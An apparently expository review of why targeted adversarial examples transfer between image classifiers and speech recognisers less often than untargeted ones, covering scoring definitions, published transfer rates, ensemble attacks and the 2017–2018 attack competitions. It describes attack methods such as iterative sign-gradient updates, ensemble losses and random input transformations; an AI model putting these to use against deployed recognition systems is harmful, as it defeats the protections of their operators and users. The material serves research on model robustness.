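# Why adversarial examples that force a chosen class transfer less often than those that cause any error

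## Two kinds of adversarial example and how their transfer is scored

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An attacker who has a network's weights can compute the change directly. The altered picture often fools other networks too, including ones with a different architecture that someone else trained from scratch. Researchers call this transfer. Attackers can also use it to fool systems whose weights they cannot see, and it suggests that separately trained networks share some weaknesses.

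An untargeted attack tries to make a model give any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to make it give a wrong answer the attacker picked in advance, called the target class. Untargeted examples transfer fairly easily between image classifiers, but targeted examples transfer less easily. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that the standard methods of the time hardly ever carried the target class across to a second model. Later attacks do better, but a gap remains, and its apparent size depends a good deal on what a study counts.

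The source model is the network on which the attacker computes the adversarial example, with full access to its weights. The destination model is the separately trained network that then receives the example. Many papers call the destination model the "target model", which is unrelated to the target class.

### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K raw scores, the logits z₁(x), …, z_K(x). Its answer f(x) is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

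pᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / (exp(z₁(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x)))

These are positive, they sum to one, and they keep the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable. Training lowers a loss, most often the cross-entropy, which for an input x and a class y is

J(x, y) = −log p_y(x)

The loss is close to zero when the model gives class y nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the true class, whereas an attack changes the input and keeps the weights fixed.

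The perturbation budget ε limits that change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual rule lets each value move by at most ε, most often 16. Liu and colleagues instead measured the root mean square change over the whole image, and Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, allowed 38 to collect many examples that transfer. These choices affect the results. When Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, doubled the budget from 8 to 16, the number of examples that transferred rose by more than 20%, while the number that fooled the source model rose by less than 1%.

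Both definitions start from an image x that the model f assigns to its true class y, so f(x) = y. An untargeted adversarial example is an image x′ within the budget for which f(x′) ≠ y. For a targeted example, the attacker chooses a class t ≠ y and needs f(x′) = t.

For a classifier with K classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the other K − 1 logits exceeds the true class's logit, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class's logit exceeds all K − 1 others. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack needs one favourable comparison out of 999 and a targeted attack needs all 999. Equivalently, a targeted attack succeeds when the logit margin, which is the target class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, is positive.

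### The iterative sign-gradient attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, described a simple attack that comes in both versions. The untargeted version begins with the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats one cycle:

1. Run the current image xₙ through the source model and compute the loss J(xₙ, y) for the true class.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the value rose.
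3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the result. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside 0 to 255 goes back into that range.

In one line:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)) )

The targeted version computes the loss for the target class and moves downhill:

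xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, t)) )

As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) observes, the two updates differ only in the label and the sign.

Kurakin and his co-authors set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε at 16, both formulas give 20. A pixel value that starts at 120 can then end anywhere from 104 to 136, while one that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255. Sixteen steps in the same direction reach the limit of ε, which leaves four for changes of direction. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes less computation, uses a single step of size ε.

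Later papers more often use the term projected gradient descent (PGD). The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) treats the iterative attack as equivalent to PGD when the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, though many implementations of PGD start from a random point within the budget instead of the clean image. The same update is the template for the optimisation-based methods in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023).

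Raising J(x, y) takes probability away from the true class and lets it go to any other class, while lowering J(x, t) requires it to go to the chosen class t. Kurakin and his colleagues introduced the targeted version because untargeted attacks on ImageNet tend to produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They targeted the class to which the source model gave the lowest probability for the clean image. This class usually has little in common with the true one.

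Neither version guarantees success, even on the source model. Kurakin and colleagues therefore call the resulting images "candidate" adversarial images in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, and a study of transfer has to decide what to do with the candidates that fail on the source model.

### Any error or the chosen error

The untargeted transfer rate is the share of untargeted examples that the destination model misclassifies in any way. The targeted transfer rate is the share of targeted examples that the destination model assigns to the target class. Papers also report a third measure, the share of targeted examples that the destination model misclassifies in any way.

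Papers use different names for these scores. Liu and colleagues measure untargeted transfer by the destination model's "accuracy" on the altered images, so a lower figure means better transfer, and they call the targeted transfer rate the "matching rate". *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports both "error" and "targeted success rate" for the same targeted images. Ozbulak and colleagues count a targeted example as an "untargeted" transfer if the destination model puts it in a class that is neither the true one nor the target, so an untargeted transfer rate can describe images from a targeted attack.

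Such third-class outcomes are easy to produce. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a tabby cat towards "school bus", and the models give these invented logits, with all other classes far lower:

| Class | Source model, altered image | Destination model, clean image | Destination model, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat (true class) | 6.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Egyptian cat | 5.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
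| School bus (target class) | 14.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 |

On the source model, the attack succeeds with a logit margin of 14.0 − 6.0 = 8.0. On the destination model, the perturbation also shifts the logits in the intended direction, raising "school bus" by 5.5 and lowering "tabby cat" by 4.0. But "Egyptian cat" loses only 0.5 and ends up with the highest logit, so the margin for "school bus" is 6.5 − 9.0 = −2.5. Softmax over the three classes gives "Egyptian cat" about 69% of the probability, "tabby cat" 25% and "school bus" 6%. The example therefore counts as a successful transfer if any error is enough, but not if the model must predict the target class.

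A yes-or-no score doesn't show how far the target class has climbed in the ranking. If the target class rises from 700th place to third, the attack has partly transferred, but it still counts as a failure in the targeted transfer rate. Gu and colleagues recommend also looking at the rank of the class of interest, which is the true class for an untargeted attack and the target class for a targeted one.

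Near misses like "Egyptian cat" are common among real errors. Ozbulak and colleagues examined 289,244 examples that had transferred between seven ImageNet networks. The destination model put 71% of them in one of the five classes it had ranked highest for the clean image. Among examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives, about 85% were classified as another animal in the same group. The perturbation budget was more than twice the usual 16, so the exact shares may not hold at 16. Still, counting any error as a success evidently includes many mistakes that would not count if the target were a distant class.

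### What the definitions settle

For any one set of targeted images, the rate of target-class hits cannot exceed the rate of errors, because every hit is also an error. But the two rates can rank attacks in opposite orders. Inkawhich and colleagues compared two variants of an attack on a network's intermediate layers, with DenseNet-121 as the source model and VGG19 as the destination. The variant that also pushed the image away from its true class caused errors on 91.9% of images and hit the target class on 21.7%. The variant that also rewarded any large change in the intermediate features caused errors on fewer images (81.2%) but hit the target class on more (29.0%).

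No such inequality connects the untargeted transfer rate with the targeted one, because the two are measured on different altured images. For example, an untargeted attack that stops as soon as the source model errs might have 20% of its examples transfer, while a targeted attack that continues until the source model is certain of the target class might have 30% of its examples assigned to that class by another model. The definitions allow this, but they do guarantee a weaker inequality. An attacker who wants any error can use a targeted attack, so at a given budget the best achievable untargeted rate is at least as high as the best achievable targeted rate. The size of the gap has to be measured by experiment.

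Which of the two attacks causes more errors can depend on whether they are tested on the source model or on another model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, with a perturbation budget of 16, the targeted attack made the source model err on 99% to 100% of images, compared with 73% to 79% for the untargeted version. On other models, the untargeted version caused more errors. Success on the source model is therefore a poor guide to either transfer rate.

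### Which images count

Papers also differ in the denominator they use for the transfer rate. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) divides the number of successes on the destination model by the number of all examples, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. Gu and colleagues divide by only the examples that succeeded on the source model. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of classifiers that resist transfer, defines transfer as a joint event in which both models classify the clean image correctly and, after the attack, both err or, if the attack is targeted, both output the target class.

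Suppose the source and destination models both correctly classify 1,000 of 1,400 images. A targeted attack on those 1,000 makes the source model predict the target class for 980. The destination model misclassifies 600 of the altered images, all of them among those 980, and assigns 50 of the 600 to the target class.

| Denominator | Any error | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,400 images drawn (joint rate) | 42.9% | 3.6% |
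| The 1,000 images that both models classify correctly | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| The 980 successes on the source model (conditional rate) | 61.2% | 5.1% |

Of the 600 errors, 50 are in the target class and the other 550 are in classes that are neither correct nor the target. If errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, we would expect fewer than one of the 600 to be in the target class, so 50 is far more than chance would produce, even though the rate looks poor.

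The assumption about the 980 source successes matters a little. If the 20 source failures all fooled the destination model, only 580 of its errors would come from source successes, and the conditional error rate would be 59.2%. In the unlikely case that all 20 also hit the target class on the destination model, the conditional targeted rate would drop to 3.1%. The denominator matters far more for an attack that often fails on its own source model. With 500 source successes instead of 980, the same 50 hits would give a conditional targeted rate of 10%, even though the attack would be no more successful on the destination model.

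Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, a doctoral thesis, defends the conditional rate. For a source model S and a destination model D, the targeted version is

P[ D(x′) = t | S(x) = D(x) = y and S(x′) = t ]

The joint rate equals this probability multiplied by the probability of the condition, so it also varies with the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the source. *TREND* (2020), another paper on groups of classifiers, notes that the raw count of transferred examples is higher for more accurate models simply because they leave more correct answers to overturn. The conditional rate is useful for studying what models share. It also applies to an attacker who tests each image on the source model and discards the failures. The rate over all images applies to an attacker who must use every image.

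Kurakin and colleagues scored the same experiment both ways, using two copies of the Inception v3 classifier that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Among examples that succeeded against the first copy, 46% of untargeted ones and 13% of targeted ones made the second copy err. Over all 1,000 images, the figures were 51% and 32%. Most of the rise from 13% to 32% probably comes from ordinary errors, since a model of this type misclassifies about 22% of clean images. Both targeted figures count any error, not just predictions of the chosen class, so neither is a targeted transfer rate. Liu and colleagues excluded clean errors by using only images that all five of their models classified correctly, but this left a test set of 100 images, so each image shifts a rate by one percentage point.

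Comparisons across papers, or even within one, can mislead when attack budgets or definitions of success differ. Inkawhich and colleagues tested targeted attacks at a budget of 16 but untargeted ones at 4 and 8, because they considered the untargeted task easier. The difference between their untargeted and targeted rates therefore understates the gap at equal budgets. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) reports a mean transfer "success rate" over 20 networks of 75% for targeted PGD and 46% for untargeted PGD, apparently the reverse of the usual finding. This would be evidence against the gap only if the 75% counts images that reached the target class. If it counts any error, the targeted transfer rate could still be low.

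## Transfer rates measured side by side on image classifiers

A fair comparison of the two transfer rates uses the same images, networks and amount of perturbation for both. Liu and colleagues came close to this with five publicly available ImageNet networks. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share a design and differ in depth, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have a different design. For each of the 100 test images, the researchers hand-picked a target class far in meaning from the true class, such as "hamster" for a picture of broccoli.

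Both attacks started from the clean image and took 100 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. The untargeted attack lowered −log(1 − p_y(x′)), which falls as the true class loses probability, and the targeted attack lowered the cross-entropy J(x′, t). Liu and colleagues set no hard limit on the perturbation and controlled its size through the learning rate. The root mean square change was about 23 for both attacks, whereas the usual limit of 16 on the change to any pixel value would keep it at or below 16.

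Each cell in the table below gives the untargeted transfer rate and then the targeted transfer rate, in percent.

| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87 / 2 | 82 / 1 | 81 / 1 | 89 / 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 / 3 | – | 79 / 3 | 79 / 2 | 88 / 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 / 4 | 80 / 2 | – | 79 / 1 | 82 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 78 / 2 | 83 / 1 | 83 / 2 | – | 95 / 1 |
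| GoogLeNet | 61 / 1 | 62 / 1 | 66 / 0 | 81 / 1 | – |

The untargeted transfer rate averages 80% over the 20 pairs, and the targeted rate averages 1.6%. Every example had succeeded on its source network, so failures at the source cannot explain the difference. Part of the 80% comes from the size of the perturbation alone, since random noise of about the same size made the five networks misclassify 14% to 33% of images. The noise never produced the target class.

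When Liu and colleagues raised the root mean square perturbation to about 31, the targeted transfer rate stayed between 0% and 5%. Counting an example as successful if the target class was among the second network's five highest-ranked classes raised the rate only slightly, to between 1% and 11% at the original perturbation size. The higher rates came from pairs of ResNets.

Untargeted examples can also fail to transfer. With a root mean square change between 1.2 and 1.6, they fooled their source network every time but fooled the other networks on at most 16% of images. An example that only just crosses the source network's boundary is a poor test of transfer, whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. Targeted attacks that take a single gradient step are also a poor test, because they reached the target class on the source network for only about one image in 100, which left almost nothing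 to transfer.

### Larger surveys of network pairs

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, extended the comparison to 18 ImageNet networks from seven design families, for a total of 306 ordered pairs of source and destination. They drew 1,000 images, dropped those the source network misclassified, and ran both untargeted and targeted attacks. The targets were either random classes or the class to which the source network assigned the lowest probability.

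Su and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful whenever the target class was among the destination network's top five, which favoured targeted attacks. Untargeted transfer was still much higher in general. They also allowed large perturbations. The iterative attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 of its full range, nearly five times the usual limit of 16 out of 255. They published the pairwise rates as heat maps, so their survey establishes the direction of the gap better than its size.

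The survey also found that transfer rates depended heavily on the choice of networks. With the iterative untargeted attack, transfer between different depths of the same ResNet, DenseNet or VGG design was close to 100%, while transfer to other designs could be far lower. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources for both kinds of attack. Transfer between two networks sometimes worked much better in one direction. Examples made on VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but the reverse happened much less often. A study that tests only one or two pairs of networks could therefore report almost any untargeted rate, depending on which pairs it chose.

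Klause and Bunzel measured higher transfer rates for targeted PGD than for untargeted PGD. They also report averages of 87.06% for targeted attacks and 87.07% for untargeted ones, but these are for attacks on the source network itself and don't measure transfer.

The transfer results are harder to interpret because the tables do not specify whether a targeted success means reaching the chosen class or causing any error. They give a mean transfer rate of 93% over 20 networks for the targeted Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. That figure is hard to believe if it counts only examples that reach the chosen class, since Liu and colleagues got at most 5% with very large perturbations. Counting any error would not make it much more plausible, because Su and colleagues found that this attack transferred worse than the others they tried.

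The numbers would make more sense if the transfer tables showed the share of images that the destination network still classified correctly. Untargeted PGD would then cause errors on 54% of images and targeted PGD on 25%, which is the usual order, and the attacks that make the smallest changes would hardly transfer. This would also explain why AlexNet and SqueezeNet, two of the less accurate classifiers, have some of the lowest "success" rates. But this reading is only a guess, since Klause and Bunzel treat the figures as attack success and conclude that complex networks are more vulnerable. It would also require the tables for source and destination networks to measure opposite things.

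### When the attacker leaves the class open

An untargeted example can get the same wrong label from a second network even though nobody chose that label. Liu and colleagues found that, among their untargeted examples from VGG-16 that fooled a second network, 17% to 23% received the same wrong label from both networks. If errors were spread evenly across the classes, about 0.1% would match.

Their tables show that 15 to 19 of the 100 untargeted examples from VGG-16 received the same wrong label from VGG-16 and the destination network, depending on the destination. Only one or two of the 100 targeted examples from VGG-16 did. A specific wrong label therefore transferred roughly ten times as often when the attack could use any wrong class. Some classes were easy to reach from many images. For example, VGG-16 labelled 15% of its untargeted examples "jigsaw puzzle", and the ResNets gave that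 label to 8% to 12% of them. This suggests that targeted transfer is difficult partly because the attack must reach an assigned class that may be far away.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, also scored one set of examples in both ways. Their "targeted" transfer means that the destination model gives the same wrong label as the source model. Because both scores come from identical images, differences in attack strength cannot affect the comparison. They trained 101 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, used one as the source, and tested each example on the other 100. The transfer expectation of an example x′ is the share of destination models D₁, …, D₁₀₀ to which it transfers:

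E(x′) = (T(D₁, x′) + … + T(D₁₀₀, x′)) / 100

Here T is 1 if the example transfers to that model and 0 if it does not.

The MNIST test used 100 adversarial examples made from each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The mean transfer rate was 8% for any error and 2% for the same error. The CIFAR-10 test used 100 examples made from each of 100 small colour photographs, and the mean rates were 36% and 23%. So about a quarter of the transferred errors on MNIST kept their label, and nearly two thirds did on CIFAR-10. Both collections have only ten classes, so if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 11% would keep their label. The transfer rates are low partly because the attack places its examples very close to the source model's decision boundary.

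Images differed widely around these averages. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the untargeted expectation was 0.18 over all examples but averaged 0.02 among examples made from the same image. Examples made from a few images transferred to most of the models, while those from many others transferred to almost none. No image had a targeted expectation above 0.6.

The source model's starting weights also affected transfer. Katzir and Elovici made matched examples on two CIFAR-10 source models that differed only in their starting weights. The outcomes agreed in about 80% of cases for both kinds of transfer, but mostly because neither example transferred. Without those cases, agreement fell to 27% for any error and 14% for the same error. They conclude that an attacker who must not fail cannot rely on transfer, even when the average rate is high.

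### Attacks on several networks at once

Liu and colleagues got the target class to transfer much more often by computing each example on four networks together and testing it on the fifth. Their ensemble attack averages the probabilities that the four networks give to the target class and lowers the negative logarithm of that average:

L(x′) = −log( ¼ · (p₁,ₜ(x′) + p₂,ₜ(x′) + p₃,ₜ(x′) + p₄,ₜ(x′)) )

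Here pᵢ,ₜ(x′) is the probability that source network i assigns to the target class t. At each of the 100 steps, the attack computes an Adam update for each network and applies the sum of the four updates to the image. A perturbation that works on four different networks should be more likely to work on a fifth.

| Held-out destination | Targeted, one source network | Targeted, four source networks | Target class in top five, four source networks | Untargeted, four source networks |
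|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–5% | 38% | 87% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 88% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–2% | 46% | 86% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 51% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 0–1% | 11% | 32% | 95% |

All the targeted columns use a root mean square change of about 30 or 31, so larger perturbations do not explain the jump from the second column to the third. The targeted transfer rate averages 32% and the untargeted rate 97%, even though the untargeted attack in the last column used a change of only about 17. At equal distortion, the gap between the two attacks would be wider.

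The top-five column shows that failed attacks came closer to the target class when they used four source networks instead of one. With one source, the target class usually stayed far down the destination network's ranking. With four sources, it reached the top five for most images on four of the five destination networks, and often missed first place by a few ranks.

The ensemble attack reached the target class on its own source networks in 63% to 99% of cases. It can fail on one of them because it averages the networks' probabilities before computing the loss. If three networks give the target class a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29, so fooling the fourth network would improve the loss very little.

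### Architectures shared by the ensemble and the destination

The ensemble still contained two other ResNets when Liu and colleagues held out a ResNet, but no network of the same design when they held out VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. The results closely match this division, with 38% to 46% for the ResNets, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet.

Untargeted examples from a single source network fooled GoogLeNet more often than they fooled almost any other network, with error rates from 82% to 95%. Steering it to a chosen class was still hard unless the ensemble included a network of similar design, so the difficulty isn't simply that GoogLeNet is harder to fool. With five networks and 100 images, the pattern can only suggest that shared design matters, but it fits the finding by Su and colleagues that untargeted examples transfer best within a family of networks.

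Architectural overlap between the ensemble and the destination model can also hide differences between attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2021) compared three loss functions for targeted ensemble attacks. With overlap, all three reached targeted transfer rates of 84% to 88% after 100 iterations. Without it, their rates diverged. A high rate from an ensemble that includes architectures similar to the destination model's is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would transfer to an unfamiliar architecture.

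### The 2017 and 2018 competitions

Google Brain organised a public contest in 2017 that ran untargeted and targeted attacks against the same set of defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences for the final round. The organisers used 5,000 secret images with ImageNet labels and randomly chose a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100. Attackers could not query the defences.

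An attack's score was its untargeted or targeted transfer rate, averaged over all the defences. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won both tracks, scoring 0.78 with its untargeted attack and 0.40 with its targeted one. The organisers' best baselines scored 0.35 untargeted and 0.20 targeted.

The ratio of two to one is smaller than in the results of Liu and colleagues, probably because much of the 0.40 did not come from transfer. TSAIL saw no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it aimed its targeted attack at a few public networks that it expected defenders to use, such as Inception v3 and several adversarially trained networks, whose training had included adversarial examples. Where a defence relied on one of those networks, the attacker effectively had the defence's weights. The worst-case scores support this interpretation. Every targeted attack faced at least one defence on which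 it never produced the target class, while the best untargeted attack by this measure fooled even its most resistant defence on 34% of images.

Another leading team, FatFingers, tested single-source targeted attacks on 1,000 images and found the same pattern as Liu and colleagues. The attacks lowered the accuracy of other networks, but the rate of target-class hits was close to zero. The team also changed how an ensemble combines its members. Instead of averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm, it averaged the separate losses:

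L(x′) = −(1/M) · (log p₁,ₜ(x′) + … + log p_M,ₜ(x′))

With this version, a single network that gives the target class a probability near zero produces a very large loss, so the attack must account for that network. In the team's tests, this version outperformed probability averaging at the same number of iterations.

A successor contest, CAAD 2018, kept nearly the same rules but fixed the budget at 32 and cut the computing time. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) report the development tests of the team that won both attack tracks. The tests used 1,000 images and included NASNet, a network designed by automated search and used in none of the ensembles. The team started from TSAIL's momentum attack, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one so that the direction changes less from step to step.

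| Attack | Steps | Inception v3 (in ensemble) | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 (in ensemble) | NASNet (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted momentum | 7 | 100% | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| Targeted momentum | 10 | 99.7% | 87.4% | 0.12% |
| Targeted momentum | 1,000 | 100% | 96.4% | 0.52% |
| Targeted, random resizing and padding | 10 | 73.5% | 17.9% | 0.86% |
| Targeted, random resizing and padding | 100 | 97.4% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
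| Targeted, random resizing and padding | 1,000 | 100% | 91.7% | 71.5% |
| Targeted, smoothed gradients | 10 | 99.8% | 82.4% | 29.6% |
| Targeted, smoothing and randomisation | 10 | 98.1% | 72.7% | 45.9% |

The first two rows show the sharpest contrast in any of these studies. On the same held-out network, the untargeted attack succeeded 92.9% of the time and the targeted attack 0.12%. The untargeted attack used eight source networks and the targeted one used five. But both nearly always succeeded on Inception v3, and running the targeted attack for a hundred times as many steps barely changed its result on NASNet.

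The targeted examples were fragile even when the network stayed the same. One of the test defences randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 from the ensemble. This preprocessing lowered the success rate of the ten-step targeted momentum attack from 87.4% to 0.05%. The untargeted attack's success rate fell only from 98.5% to 71.5%.

For the untargeted track, Sharma and colleagues instead submitted a network trained in advance to produce perturbations. It caused NASNet to misclassify every image and led classifiers to label most inputs "jigsaw puzzle", a class that also recurred in the untargeted results of Liu and colleagues. Sharma's team then built a defence that output the second most likely class whenever the first was "jigsaw puzzle", which raised accuracy against this attack from 23.8% to 42.0%.

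The lower rows of the table show that near-zero targeted transfer was due to the attacks in use, since the same ensemble could reach 71.5% on NASNet. They also help to explain why the 2017 contestants didn't discover this. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks that year, tried random image transformations in his targeted attack but dropped them because they severely reduced success even on the source networks. Sharma and colleagues saw the same loss at ten steps, when success on the adversarially trained source network was only 17.9%. The transformations helped after 100 steps or more, but the contest's time limits allowed about 20 in 2017 and 10 in 2018.

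## Experiments that make the target more or less demanding

A target can be demanding because it is far from the model's answer on the clean input, as "school bus" is for a photograph of a cat, or because it fixes a large part of the output, as when an attacker wants a speech recogniser to write out a particular sentence. If transfer falls steadily as the target becomes more demanding, then "any error" is the least demanding target, and the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer is a matter of degree.

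### The target's rank on the clean image

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson tested how the target's distance from the true class affects transfer. They moved the target down the ranking of classes for the clean image, from second place, just behind the true class, to 1,000th and last. They used the 1,000 development images from the 2017 competition and kept the perturbation budget at 16. They compared three losses: cross-entropy, the logit loss (which only raises the target class's logit) and Po+Trip, which combines a distance from hyperbolic geometry with a term that pushes the image away from its true class. The table gives targeted transfer rates in percent.

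| Target's rank on the clean image | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

The preprint doesn't name the source and destination models for this test, but they were probably ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, with 300 steps per attack. For that pair, the preprint reports rates of 42.6%, 54.7% and 72.5% with the competition's preassigned targets, close to the 500th-place row. This was also the easiest of the preprint's 12 single-source pairs, so the table is weak evidence of absolute rates on other networks.

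Every row of the table uses a single target class out of 1,000, so the number of acceptable answers is constant. Changing only the target's initial rank lowers the transfer rate with cross-entropy loss from 89.9% to 25.1%. A randomly chosen target would, on average, be near the middle of the table, and the least-likely class, which Kurakin and colleagues used, belongs in the last row. Two studies can therefore report very different targeted transfer rates just because they chose their targets differently.

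Which attack works best also depends on the target. Cross-entropy beats the logit loss by 6 percentage points when the target is the second-ranked class, but it does worse than the logit loss with the tenth-ranked class and trails by 28 points with the last-ranked class. Zhao and colleagues warn that testing only on easy targets would wrongly suggest that cross-entropy is the best attack.

The likely reason is that an easy target needs little optimization. The gradient of the cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. When the target is already the second most likely class, the true class is its main rival, and cross-entropy lowers the true class's logit directly. But the gradient shrinks as the source model becomes certain of the target, so the attack stops making progress, whereas the gradient of the logit loss does not shrink.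 Stopping early matters little when the target was close to begin with, but it matters a great deal when the target has to overtake hundreds of classes on an unfamiliar model.

Rank is an imperfect measure of distance because low-ranked classes also tend to look nothing like the object in the picture. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a low starting logit from the effect of the target's visual features being missing from the image.

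### Whole sentences as targets

A targeted attack on a speech recogniser adds faint noise to a recording so that the system transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. Such a system has far more possible outputs than an image classifier. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, though most are nonsense.

"Any error" is a very weak standard here. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, set untargeted attacks aside because they often cause only spelling mistakes. Researchers therefore usually count wrong words. The word error rate compares a transcript with a reference sentence of N words:

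WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, missing and inserted words. Insertions can push the rate above 100%.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, turn this into two success measures. For a true sentence y, a target sentence t and an altered recording x′, they are

- untargeted success = min(1, WER of f(x′) against y)
- targeted success = max(0, 1 − WER of f(x′) against t)

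Suppose the speaker says "he went home before the rain", the target is "turn off all the cameras", and the destination model outputs "turn of all cameras". One target word is wrong and one is missing, so the WER against the target is 2/5 and the targeted success is 60%. None of the six original words appears in the output, so the untargeted success is 100%. A study that required the exact target sentence would count this output as a failure. Averaged over many recordings, the share of exact matches cannot exceed the word-level success.

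### Targeted attacks that did not transfer

Early experiments found no transfer of targeted examples. In *The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, that differed only in their random seed. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and made 17,243 adversarial versions aimed at 11 sentences such as "open the door". None produced its target sentence on another copy, even among that copy's ten most likely transcripts. The researchers then trained copies with the same seed, which still differed slightly because graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order. Again, no examples transferred. None of about 240,000 examples made with projected gradient descent transferred either.

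They also ran a speech version of the rank test, using the source model's second or third most likely transcript as the target. Their illustration of a second-place transcript for "Mary had a little lamb" is "Mary belittled a lamb".

| Target | Transfer rate, low distortion | Transfer rate, high distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% |
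| Unrelated sentence | 0% | 0% |

So a whole target sentence can transfer between these networks if it is close enough to the original. Examples also transferred much more often when they were made audibly noisier so that the source model would transcribe them with more confidence.

*The Faults in our ASRs* attributes the failure for unrelated sentences to differences between the decision boundaries of separately trained networks. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues instead that the perturbations were overfitted to one DeepSpeech model. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that used a random noise model and transferred from the Kaldi recogniser to the commercial iFlytek system. But Abdullah, Warren and colleagues suspect that iFlytek was running a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model, in which case the two systems were not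 independent.

A later test in *DistriBlock* (2023), a paper on detecting adversarial audio, supports the negative result. When targeted examples were played to other recognisers, the word error rates measured against the target transcription were much closer to 100% than to 0%.

### Longer and shorter outputs in a small recogniser

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) found that the transfer rate with DeepSpeech stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they could not tell which property of the recogniser prevented transfer. They switched to a toy recogniser with about 250,000 adjustable weights that transcribes one-second recordings of the spoken numbers one to nine.

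They trained five copies of the model with identical settings, including the seed, and attacked each recording with each of the other eight numbers as the target. They kept only examples that the source model classified with more than 99% confidence. The targeted transfer rate between copies was 42%. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time and retrained all five copies.

| Set-up | Targeted transfer rate |
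|---|---|
| Original toy recogniser | 42% |
| One label for the whole recording, instead of a character for each short frame | 99% |
| Vocabulary of 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four numbers instead of one | 4% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent network | 88% |
| Learned layers in place of the fixed audio filters | 60% |
| Handwritten digits, flattened into a line of pixels, instead of audio | 19% |

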